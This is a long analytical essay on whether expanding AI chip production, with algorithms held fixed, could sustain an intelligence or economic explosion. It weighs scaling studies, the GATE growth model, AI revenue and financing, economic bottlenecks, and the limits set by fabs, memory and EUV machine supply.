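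On balance, a decade of chip growth with frozen algorithms would produce something closer to a labour explosion than an intelligence explosion. This weakens the chip production thesis less than it might seem, because Trammell's doubts are about research, where duplicated work is worthless. Making chips is mostly goods production, where doubling every input at least doubles the output. A very large workforce of merely competent AI systems could be poor at generating new ideas and still be very good at running the existing industry at a larger scale. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* seems to predict something similar, with slow learners setting off an industrial explosion before the new ideas arrive.

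### What past progress owed to compute

Another way to test the premise is to look at existing models. Mertens and colleagues collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation that splits each model's score into the effects of its compute, its release period, its developer and a remainder particular to the model. The period effect captures algorithmic progress shared across the field, and the developer effect captures any "secret sauce" particular to the developer.

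Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 (a 0.79 increase in log-odds). A model that answers 50% of the questions correctly would reach 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times. Shared algorithmic progress over the whole period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Compute explained only about a third of the differences in scores across all 809 models, but among the very best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute and find that scaling alone could account for the entire rise in the top score.

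That last result should be treated with caution because it relies on a roughly 5,000-fold increase in the top model's compute. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 14-fold between the middle of the study's first period and the middle of its last. The comparison begins with Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the much stronger GPT-4, and ends with GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't published. Measured in orders of magnitude, a 5,000-fold increase in compute against a 7.5-fold gain from shared algorithms gives compute about 81% of the credit. A 14-fold increase gives it about 57%. Compute probably contributed more than half, but "almost everything" overstates its share.

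However, the study also found that, for a fixed and fairly low score, the major developers needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period than at the start. Algorithms seem to have done less to improve the best model than to reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Epoch AI has found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell about 13-fold a year from 2023, partly because hardware became cheaper. Freezing algorithms might therefore limit the number of copies a developer could afford more than the quality of its best model.

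*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which traced most past efficiency gains to innovations whose benefits appear at large scale, gives another reason to be careful with such divisions. The team removed modern components from a small transformer one by one to measure how much compute each saved. Most individual changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM networks, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold because the changes partly overlap.

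The choice of baseline matters even more. If a developer keeps training the same type of modern transformer on more and more compute, its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. This happens without any new invention, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale. Its advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at a factor of two, so by that comparison the algorithms don't improve at all. To the extent that recorded algorithmic progress comes from scaling up existing algorithms, a GPT-sized jump might need less than a thousand times the chips, but the experiments are too small to show how much less.

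### Chips as research equipment

How fast human researchers improve algorithms may also depend on how many chips they have, because they need chips to test their ideas. This is especially true if the best ideas only work at large scale, since a small test might make a future breakthrough look useless. Epoch AI warns that slower growth in compute could make it harder for AI companies to run the experiments that lead to new algorithms.

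Whitfill and colleagues turn this into a model. Let *A* be the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* the compute that researchers spend on experiments. Then

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

(This β is unrelated to the one in the equation for the chip stock.) A larger β means that ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, and a larger λ means progress responds more strongly to extra experiments. When *E* keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI. At that ratio, ten times as many chips would eventually make algorithms about nine times as efficient, so effective compute would rise about 89-fold instead of tenfold.

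That is the optimistic version, because it treats experiments as the only thing that limits research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues also include human researchers, with about two-thirds of the weight. If the number of researchers stayed the same, ten times the chips would only about double the efficiency of the algorithms. Applied to the time that a GPT-sized jump takes, these assumptions give:

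| | Chips double every year | Chips triple every year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms frozen | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| Fixed number of human researchers with more experiments | 7.6 years | 4.8 years |
| Experiments are the only limit | 5.1 years | 3.2 years |

Even the most favourable combination only about matches the recent pace of one jump every three years. But the table shows that more chips can improve AI considerably more with human researchers than without them, even if AI never does any research. The additional algorithmic progress in the lower rows comes only from the additional chips, so it is part of the chip production loop, as are the larger training runs.

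Whitfill and colleagues also used the same model to estimate how a slowdown in compute spending after about 2028, which OpenAI projects for itself, would affect the time horizons of its models. On the simple trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029, but with the slowdown this would happen in 2033. For month-long tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If returns to compute diminish at the top of the range, as their data weakly suggest, the delays would be longer.

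The forecast follows from the assumption that experiments limit algorithmic progress, which the historical data can't really test. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2018 to 2025, but so did many other things, including the number of researchers, so it is hard to tell what caused the growth in time horizons. A real slowdown in compute growth would provide much better evidence, because we could see whether algorithmic progress slowed too.

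### The need for more data

Under Chinchilla scaling, a training run with a thousand times as much compute needs about 32 times as much data, and the supply of good human writing won't grow 32-fold in a decade. A developer could enlarge the network without adding data, but the returns would be worse. The Llama 3.1 models are a small-scale example, because Meta trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-weight versions on the same text. In the unadjusted results, time horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for the imbalance between model size and training data, the line became straighter. Their exponent of 0.454 comes from the adjusted results, so it describes what more compute can do if training data grows with it.

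Many forecasters aren't very worried about a data shortage. According to one influential study, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, so data needn't become a bottleneck. That may well be right for the real world, but it doesn't apply if algorithms stand still, because that kind of progress would stop. A data shortage is therefore a bigger threat to the strict thesis that growth in chip production alone could drive an intelligence explosion than to AI progress in general.

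Still, developers already know how to use chips to produce training data. One way is to have AI systems write text for training other AI systems, which is called synthetic data. AI systems can write plenty of text, and OpenAI's models may have been writing 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. But a model learns little from its own output unless something separates the good parts from the bad.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is correct. A developer can therefore have a model attempt a problem many times and automatically reward the attempts that worked. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and reasoning models get much of their skill from it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to increasing training compute about tenfold, although reasoning models also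 cost much more to run. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* predicts that AI systems will start creating the practice problems themselves, which would remove another need for human labour.

Reinforcement learning can use many more chips without new algorithms, but it is unclear how much a developer would gain from them. Cunningham and colleagues noted in September 2026 that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remained largely unpublished. There is thus no public figure equivalent to the 0.093 or 0.454 for what may be the most important use of additional training compute.

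They also distinguish between the narrow abilities that help with improving algorithms and the broad ones that matter for the economy. More compute might be enough for AI to surpass people at the narrow kind, while a lack of suitable data holds back the broad kind. The line between the two wouldn't be perfectly clean, because results are easy to check in most programming and much of mathematics as well as in AI research. But many valuable jobs have no quick test of success. It can take years to find out whether someone chose the right site for a factory, and more chips won't shorten that wait. Growth in chips alone would probably make AI much better at work that a computer can check, but only slowly better at the kind of work that goes into building a fab.

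## Whether AI can pay for its own expansion

How far reinvestment can expand the chip stock depends on how AI's revenue responds to the number of chips. If an AI company always spends the same share of its revenue on chips, and the price of chips stays constant, then β in the equation for the chip stock is the number of times revenue doubles when the stock doubles once. The stock's growth rate therefore keeps from falling only if doubling the number of chips at least doubles revenue.

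### Why twice the chips might earn more than twice as much

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* (2025) that AI has increasing returns to scale. A company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, so it can use extra compute both to run more copies and to make each copy better.

The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that twice as much inference compute gives twice the output from a given model. The second is that training and inference compute can replace each other at a steady rate, so that a model with ten times the training compute can match the old output with 10<sup>c</sup> times less inference compute. Together these imply

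output ∝ I × T<sup>c</sup>

where *I* is inference compute and *T* is training compute. Doubling both multiplies output by 2<sup>1+c</sup>. Erdil and Besiroglu put *c* at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, which means that twice the compute gives four times the output.

In one example, a company uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and another 10<sup>26</sup> to run it. Doubling the inference compute doubles the output. Doubling the training compute instead also doubles it, because the better model gets more out of each operation. If the company does both, its total compute doubles and its output quadruples. This requires no new algorithm, so the argument still works in the strictest version of the chip production thesis.

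In practice, companies can only trade training compute for inference compute over a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this limit needn't matter if both grow together, because their ratio then stays within the workable range. But output per chip can't rise forever, because producing a word takes at least one operation, however good the model is.

They also describe a toy economy in which AI systems manufacture chips, all output consists of chips, and nothing wears out. With *c* = 1 and half of the chips used for training, the stock *K* and the accumulated training compute *T* follow

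dK/dt = ½KT and dT/dt = ½K

If the stock *K* and training compute *T* both start at 1, the first doubling of the stock takes 1.05 units of time, the second 0.65 and the third 0.43. The stock becomes infinite after about 3.14 units. In the exact solution, *T* ends up growing only with the square root of *K*, because training compute takes time to accumulate and an accelerating stock leaves less time for it. This makes β 1.5, still well above 1. The essay's informal explanation, in which *T* doubles whenever *K* does and so doubles the growth rate, overstates the acceleration because it implies a β of 2.

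The bigger problem is that Erdil and Besiroglu set price effects aside, and these could easily reverse the result. If doubling compute quadruples output, revenue doubles only if the price falls by no more than half. For that to happen, customers would have to buy at least four times as much when the price halves. If they bought only three times as much, doubling compute would raise revenue by about 67%, and β would be roughly 0.74.

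Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the market as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which compute gets cheaper but usage grows so fast that total spending keeps rising. If lower prices are causing the growth in usage, customers respond strongly enough for revenue to grow, but it could still grow more slowly than the number of chips.

### Revenue and compute so far

80,000 Hours makes the same argument using revenue instead of output, and supports it with recent growth rates. Frontier companies' compute has grown three- to fourfold a year, and their revenue four- to fivefold. At the midpoints of these ranges, revenue has doubled 1.2 times for every doubling of compute. This is above 1 but well below the 2 that stable prices and a *c* of 1 would give.

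Algorithms also improved over the same period, which counts against the strict thesis. If effective compute grew about tenfold a year, as Forethought estimates, then revenue doubled only 0.65 times for each doubling of effective compute. If algorithms stopped improving, effective compute would grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Doubling the chips would then raise revenue by about 57%, and the loop would weaken with every round.

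This calculation is crude. It could be too pessimistic, because businesses take years to adopt a technology and some of the revenue from today's models hasn't arrived yet, or too optimistic, because many customers would have tried AI even if it hadn't improved. Still, the growth rates favour the loop only if chips are credited with gains that algorithms helped produce.

Revenue also follows compute only loosely at individual companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter. Yet Anthropic's compute spending has grown only about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits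 80 billion* attributes Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI in revenue largely to its coding tools. A model's capabilities seem to matter at least as much to revenue as the number of chips running it.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that extra AI becomes less useful and that competition pushes down prices, both of which work against increasing returns. It thinks neither effect has been strong enough so far, since AI is still a small part of the economy and only a few companies can offer the best models. But those companies depend on rapid progress to stay ahead of cheaper imitators. If algorithms stopped improving, imitators would have more time to catch up. They would still have to buy as many chips as the leaders, though, and that requirement might protect the leaders' prices.

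### What GATE adds

Epoch AI's GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is the most detailed attempt to simulate the whole loop. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a world economy in which a single planner divides output between consumption and investment. The planner can invest in chips, research on hardware and algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. By default, the simulation starts in 2025, with AI able to do 10% of the tasks in the economy and $200 billion a year being spent on compute.

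More training compute lets AI do more tasks, and more inference compute puts more "digital workers" on each. The share of tasks AI can do stays at 10% until effective training compute reaches about 10<sup>30.5</sup> operations. It then rises by about 15 percentage points per order of magnitude and reaches 100% at 10<sup>36.5</sup>. Letting models think longer can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. The digital workers raise output, and the planner invests part of the increase in more compute.

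GATE also assumes that about 30% of the compute stock wears out each year and that chips cost more when they are added quickly. At the default settings, adding chips at a rate of 100% of the existing stock per year costs ten times as much per chip as adding them slowly. The real stock grew faster than that in 2025 without chip prices rising anywhere near tenfold, so the assumed cost increase is probably too large.

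Even so, in GATE's default results, as 80,000 Hours summarises them, world GDP doubles within five years, by which time it is growing 20% a year. After 15 years, GDP is 30 times its starting size, 500 billion AI workers are running, and growth has reached 50% a year. Epoch AI doesn't offer such numbers as forecasts and tells users to treat them as conditional on the model's assumptions. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both helped to develop GATE, call its default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

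Much of the speed comes from the planner's willingness to pay in advance. *GATE* (2025), the post announcing Epoch AI's model, reports that the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, well before AI produces anything like that in return. The model therefore shows how much a far-sighted planner would spend on AI, but it doesn't show that AI's earnings could cover that spending.

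To bring the investment down, Potlogea and Ho made the planner in their model unsure how much AI can automate and reduced the benefit of research spending. Initial investment fell from 24% of world output to around 15%, still many times what the world actually spends. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could just as well mean that investors know something the model leaves out, a possibility Potlogea and Ho also raise.

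GATE also assumes that software can eventually do every task, although many tasks would need robots. Some omissions, such as technological progress outside AI, instead lower its growth estimates.

### Algorithms in GATE

Algorithms in GATE improve by 70% a year at the start, and the planner can buy further progress by spending more on research. By default, their efficiency can rise at most 10,000-fold, although the paper gives 100,000 in one place. Hardware improves too, by up to five orders of magnitude in computation per dollar. Potlogea and Ho explain that GATE can't produce a software explosion of the usual kind, in which AI improves rapidly without much economic growth. GATE therefore fits the version of the thesis in which the software loop exists but is too weak to sustain itself.

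These improvements account for much of the progress toward full automation. The largest training run at the start of the simulation uses 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, almost 11 orders of magnitude less than full automation requires. Longer thinking provides 2.5 of those orders of magnitude, leaving more than eight. Better algorithms and hardware could supply all the rest. If neither improved, the planner would need a training run about 200 million times larger, using only more of the same chips.

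More chips alone could automate enough tasks to speed up economic growth. Potlogea and Ho find that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. By GATE's formula, that takes a training run about 5,000 times larger than the first one, or slightly more than one GPT-sized jump. The training compute needed for full automation is extremely uncertain, because it rests on a 2020 estimate based on the human brain and evolution. At the bottom of GATE's range, a run about 60,000 times larger than the first would be enough. So in GATE, chips could cause a large acceleration without better algorithms, but the model's headline results are not evidence that they would.

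### When the leading labs run out of room

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew faster.

Both companies could outgrow the industry because they started with a small share of it. At the end of 2025, even the five developers with the most compute, including the AI labs at Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's total. Other language models, image and video generators, and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements used much of the rest. Anthropic has since agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Deals like this speed up one lab without adding to the world's supply of chips, so they aren't part of the chip production loop.

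They also can't go on for long. In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

You estimates that keeping up fourfold growth after that would require capex to more than double every year. For the stock of compute to quadruple each year, annual additions must quadruple too. Compute per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year, so spending would have to grow by a factor of 4/1.3, or about 3.1, each year. Progress looks somewhat faster in 2025, when newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold while the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, raised capex by about 70%. This suggests that compute per dollar improved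 1.6-fold, and at that rate spending would have to grow 2.5-fold each year.

If capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027, as You assumes, growth at these rates would raise it to $16–29 trillion in 2030, roughly a seventh to a quarter of the world's present output. You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy.

Expansion would cost even more if chips got neither better nor cheaper, because doubling the stock every year would mean doubling spending every year. The ten doublings in a GPT-sized jump would take annual spending from $1 trillion to about $1,000 trillion, roughly nine times the world's current annual output. A jump from chip production alone would therefore need a much larger economy or chips made much cheaper by the scale of production.

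Steady spending wouldn't expand the stock of chips much further either. When the stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is new. If production then stayed flat and a fifth of the stock wore out each year, the stock would level off at about 3.3 times its size after tripling, which is less than two doublings.

Growth in computing power may already be slowing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

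### Who is paying for the chips

So far, investors and older businesses have paid for most of the expansion. Axios reported in April 2026 that the hyperscalers would spend nearly $700 billion on capex in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156.1 billion in the first quarter and projected over $1 trillion for 2027. The Decoder puts the combined revenue of 34 leading AI startups at close to $80 billion a year, with 89% going to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the startups spent all of it on chips and data centres, they could pay for about a ninth of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex.

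This comparison leaves out some of AI's earnings. You thinks that larger recommendation models could easily be bringing Meta tens of billions of dollars a year in extra advertising revenue. Fast-growing industries also normally spend ahead of their income, since a chip bought this year will earn money for several years.

A fairer test is whether AI revenue covers the cost of the chips already in use. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the construction cost spread over five years, the total is about $8.5 billion a year before interest. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and outside forecasts are for five to six by the end of 2026, so it probably had around four in August. Its revenue was then about $10 billion a year per gigawatt. That is roughly enough to replace the chips as they wear out, but it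 leaves little for expansion, even before subtracting salaries and the cloud companies' profits. OpenAI also uses about half of its compute for research, so its revenue per gigawatt used to serve customers is considerably higher than this average.

Outside money has to make up the difference. The Decoder says Anthropic and OpenAI together burn more than $30 billion a year. Epoch AI projected in June that five large cloud companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. But in August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used the example of Anthropic to argue that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

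AI companies may also have more customers than they can serve. In an analysis that Epoch AI labels as their own view, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. If that is right, new chips should sell quickly. But as long as the loop depends on outside money, investors could stop it by losing confidence, even if the returns would eventually have been good enough.

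### Tasks that AI can't do

Even if investors stay patient, AI's earnings could level off because of the work it can't do. Economists call this a Baumol effect. When one part of the economy becomes very productive, its products get cheap, and the slower parts take up a growing share of total spending. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2018) applies the idea to AI and argues that essential tasks that are hard to improve could limit growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching acceleration and found that most were missing. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years.

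GATE's setting for this effect, ρ, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. The more negative ρ is, the more the scarcest tasks limit total effective labour. The default is −0.65, and the range goes down to −5. The table shows how much the economy's total effective labour could grow if AI did some tasks in unlimited quantities while the same number of people did each of the others.

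| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Default (ρ = −0.65) | Strongest bottleneck (ρ = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 times | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | about 1,200 times | 2.5 times |

At GATE's default, bottlenecks still allow enormous growth. At the other end of the range, an economy that has automated 99% of its tasks has only slightly more than doubled its labour. All of these figures would rise if people moved into the remaining tasks, but only full automation removes the limit. The default is based on how easily inputs replaced one another in past economies, which may be a poor guide to work that AI does.

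Expanding the AI workforce can reduce AI's total income even as it raises output. Consider an example that uses GATE's default and assumes that competition sets prices and other capital keeps pace. AI does half the tasks and people do the other half, with equal amounts of labour on each. If the AI workforce then grows tenfold without learning any new tasks, output roughly doubles, but AI's total earnings fall by about a fifth. If it grows a hundredfold, earnings fall by about three-quarters. The extra workers lower the price of AI labour so much that most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

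More copies of the same model would therefore stop paying for themselves fairly soon. AI's income can keep growing only if models become able to do new tasks, so developers have to use many of the new chips to train better models. This training is the slow and expensive part of the expansion if algorithms don't improve.

Potlogea and Ho think sceptics exaggerate these bottlenecks. When they added labour frictions, investor uncertainty and weaker incentives for research to GATE, the economy still grew 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and growth still became explosive around full automation. 80,000 Hours replies that most economists treat AI as a tool that complements workers. If AI could replace workers in every task, a shortage of human labour would no longer limit what a larger AI workforce could produce. Doubling the AI workforce, machines and factories together could then about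 double output.

The reply is correct about an economy where AI can do everything, but it doesn't show whether AI could earn enough to reach that point. 80,000 Hours itself expects that without robots, the revenue from one more chip would eventually drop below its cost.

Another question is who would buy AI's output if it put most people out of work. 80,000 Hours argues that wages would at first rise in jobs AI can't yet do, that more than half of Americans own enough to benefit from a boom, and that taxes and welfare would support everyone else's spending. This is plausible for a rich country, but much less so for one whose people own few assets and whose government collects little tax. Even without household spending, companies and governments could keep the loop going by buying chips, factories and power plants.

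The size of the market gives a rough idea of how much chip spending AI revenue could fund before robots can do physical jobs. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes one projection, excluding physical jobs, in which generative AI creates about $4.5 trillion a year in value for the US economy. If AI companies collected all of it and spent it on chips, annual capex could double about twice from $1 trillion. Potlogea and Ho estimate that the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year in total. Even that sum would allow fewer than six doublings, and AI could earn it only by doing the physical work too.

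## How fast the existing industry can make more chips

AI companies can buy chips only as fast as the industry can make them. People have to build every new factory and the machines inside it, unless robots can do the work. When orders grow faster than factory capacity, the extra spending mostly raises prices.

### Months to print a chip, years to build a fab

A fab takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Amazon has built some data centres in eight months. Patel calls fabs the most complex buildings people make. Their machines stand in clean rooms, which replace all their air every three seconds to keep out particles.

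A chipmaker also waits more than a year for an EUV machine after ordering it, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart and flies the pieces to the customer on many planes. Its staff then spend many more months rebuilding and testing it there.

An existing fab can respond much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the main processor is printed about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships and packaged about eight weeks before. The industry can therefore change which chips it makes within months, but it needs years to make many more chips in total.

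Long construction times don't rule out fast growth, since companies can start building years before they need the output. But if chip production doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build, companies breaking ground today must plan for a market eight times its present size.

Chipmakers have rarely been that bold, because they remember earlier booms that ended in gluts. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capex didn't pass its previous peak until 2025 (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*). According to Patel, the AI labs know how much they need, Nvidia plans for a bit less, and some suppliers further down the chain plan for half. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has reportedly encouraged TSMC to double its leading-edge capacity over the next decade (Paul van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*), which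 would be growth of only about 7% a year.

Customers have recently become more willing to commit in advance. ASML's customers are asking to place orders for 2029 and even 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Such orders let suppliers build for future demand, which partly makes up for the long delay.

### The shortage moves from packaging to memory and logic

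Packaging was the first serious bottleneck of the boom. Epoch AI found that in late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for the advanced packaging that AI chips need. TSMC responded by expanding quickly. At the midpoints of the estimates that Epoch AI uses, TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. This shows that parts of the industry can more than double their capacity in a year. But packaging is much simpler than printing chips, and TSMC can send some of the work to other firms.

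In 2025, the main shortage moved to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips of ordinary working memory (DRAM). The same four designers bought nearly all the world's supply in the second half of the year. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

Memory makers were badly prepared for this because they lost money in 2023 and, according to Patel, built no new fabs for three to four years. They started building again only after prices had jumped, and since a memory fab takes about two years to build, Patel expects little new fab space before late 2027 or 2028. To add capacity sooner, Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Even so, van Gerven reports that SK Hynix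 and Micron have said the shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030.

When supply can't keep up with demand, extra spending can go to higher prices instead of more chips. Patel says a gigabyte of phone memory went from $3–4 to about $12, but manufacturers still couldn't make much more of it. A buyer who spends three times as much at three times the price gets no extra memory. The earlier reinvestment calculations hold chip prices constant, so they overestimate how many chips the money buys during a shortage. High prices give manufacturers a reason to add capacity, but the new supply arrives years later.

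Logic chips, which do the calculations, were easier to get at first. AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025 and could outbid phone makers when they wanted more. That changed in 2026, when all the main AI chip families began moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expect TSMC to run these lines above their nominal capacity in late 2026 but still fall short of demand for two years, because it has no clean-room space for more machines.

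### Capacity taken from phones and PCs

Before 2026, AI chip production could grow much faster than the chip industry as a whole because AI was taking over capacity that had served other products. That source of growth runs out as AI's share approaches 100%. When AI designers used 12% of advanced logic production, taking all of it would have allowed about an eightfold increase, or three doublings. If AI reaches 86% of 3-nanometre output, taking the rest allows an increase of only 16%. The two shares cover slightly different groups of factories, but the room for further reallocation is clearly shrinking. Part of the recent growth in AI chips came from this reallocation, so it would be a mistake to extend that growth rate into the 2030s.

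Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of 2026's smartphone wafers on the 3-nanometre process to AI would let TSMC make about 1.5 million more TPUv7 chips, or 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If the calculation scales, moving all of them would yield about 6 million TPUs a year. That is roughly 14 million H100e, compared with the 20 million that companies had sold in total by the end of 2025. But the following year would bring only another 14 million, because no phone wafers would be left to move. Any further growth in production would have to come from new capacity.

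These chips would also need memory, but converting production from consumer devices to AI is much less efficient for memory. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data, and the ratio is rising towards four with the newest type. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. Because HBM needs more wafer area, this would allow only about 20–27% more HBM.

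Patel goes further, and overstates the case, by saying that phones and PCs have no more capacity to give up. In the same interview, Patel says consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand. Patel expected smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. The 2026 decline looks smaller than that. In December 2026, the market researcher IDC expected phone shipments to fall about 14% for the year, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. IDC also said that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half of available memory capacity. If so, even ending all phone and PC production would at most roughly double AI's memory supply.

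### How many gigawatts the EUV machines can support

New fabs should relieve the shortage of clean-room space over the next few years. Patel expects the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029 to be ASML's production of EUV machines, which chipmakers need for both advanced logic and memory. The calculation measures chips by the power their servers draw, and it goes as follows:

1. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory.
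2. An EUV machine prints one layer across a whole wafer in each pass. A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, so the 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, which implies a little under five passes for each memory wafer.
3. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes a year.
4. Two million passes therefore take about 3.4 machines working for a year, which Patel rounds to three and a half.
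5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML was on course to make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, which would bring the total to about 700.
6. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, if every machine works only for AI.

This total is far more than the 20 to 30 gigawatts a year that Patel says the world was adding in early 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take only about a quarter of the total.

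But most of the increase would again come from reallocation. By the same arithmetic, the roughly 345 machines in place at the end of 2026 could support almost 100 gigawatts a year, so AI currently uses perhaps a quarter of their capacity. The number of machines would only double, so an eightfold increase from 25 to 200 gigawatts would require AI's share of their time to quadruple.

After that, growth would slow sharply. Adding 100 machines a year to 700 is 14% growth. Doubling the total within one year would take 700 new machines, seven times ASML's output at that point. If ASML kept making 100 a year, the next doubling would take seven years. If its output also grew by 14% a year, each doubling would take about 5.2 years, and the ten doublings in a GPT-sized jump would take about half a century.

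### ASML's plans since the interview

ASML has already raised its production plans. In April 2026, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 standard EUV machines that year and at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) was planning about 65 in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, or about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. Patel had thought even a very aggressive expansion would take ASML only slightly above 100 by the end of the decade.

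Demand has grown faster still. In July, ASML (2026) said it had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028. According to Xinhua, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply for both years would not fully meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to increase it. ASML began building a second major campus in Eindhoven in September.

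The table compares Patel's forecast with two ways the newer plans could turn out. It starts from 275 machines and keeps Patel's 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

| | Machines made in 2030 | Total at the end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year if all serve AI | Growth of the total in 2031 if output stays level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 100 | about 700 | 200 | 14% |
| ASML reaches 110 in 2028 and stays there | 110 | about 755 | 216 | 15% |
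| ASML grows 30% every year to 2030 | 186 | about 863 | 247 | 22% |

The faster plan makes less difference by 2030 than it does later, because most of the machines in use by 2030 are already installed or will come from the first few years of expansion. If ASML kept increasing its output by 30% a year, the number of machines in use would eventually grow at that rate too, doubling every 2.6 years. That would be very fast for such a complicated machine, but ten doublings would still take 26 years.

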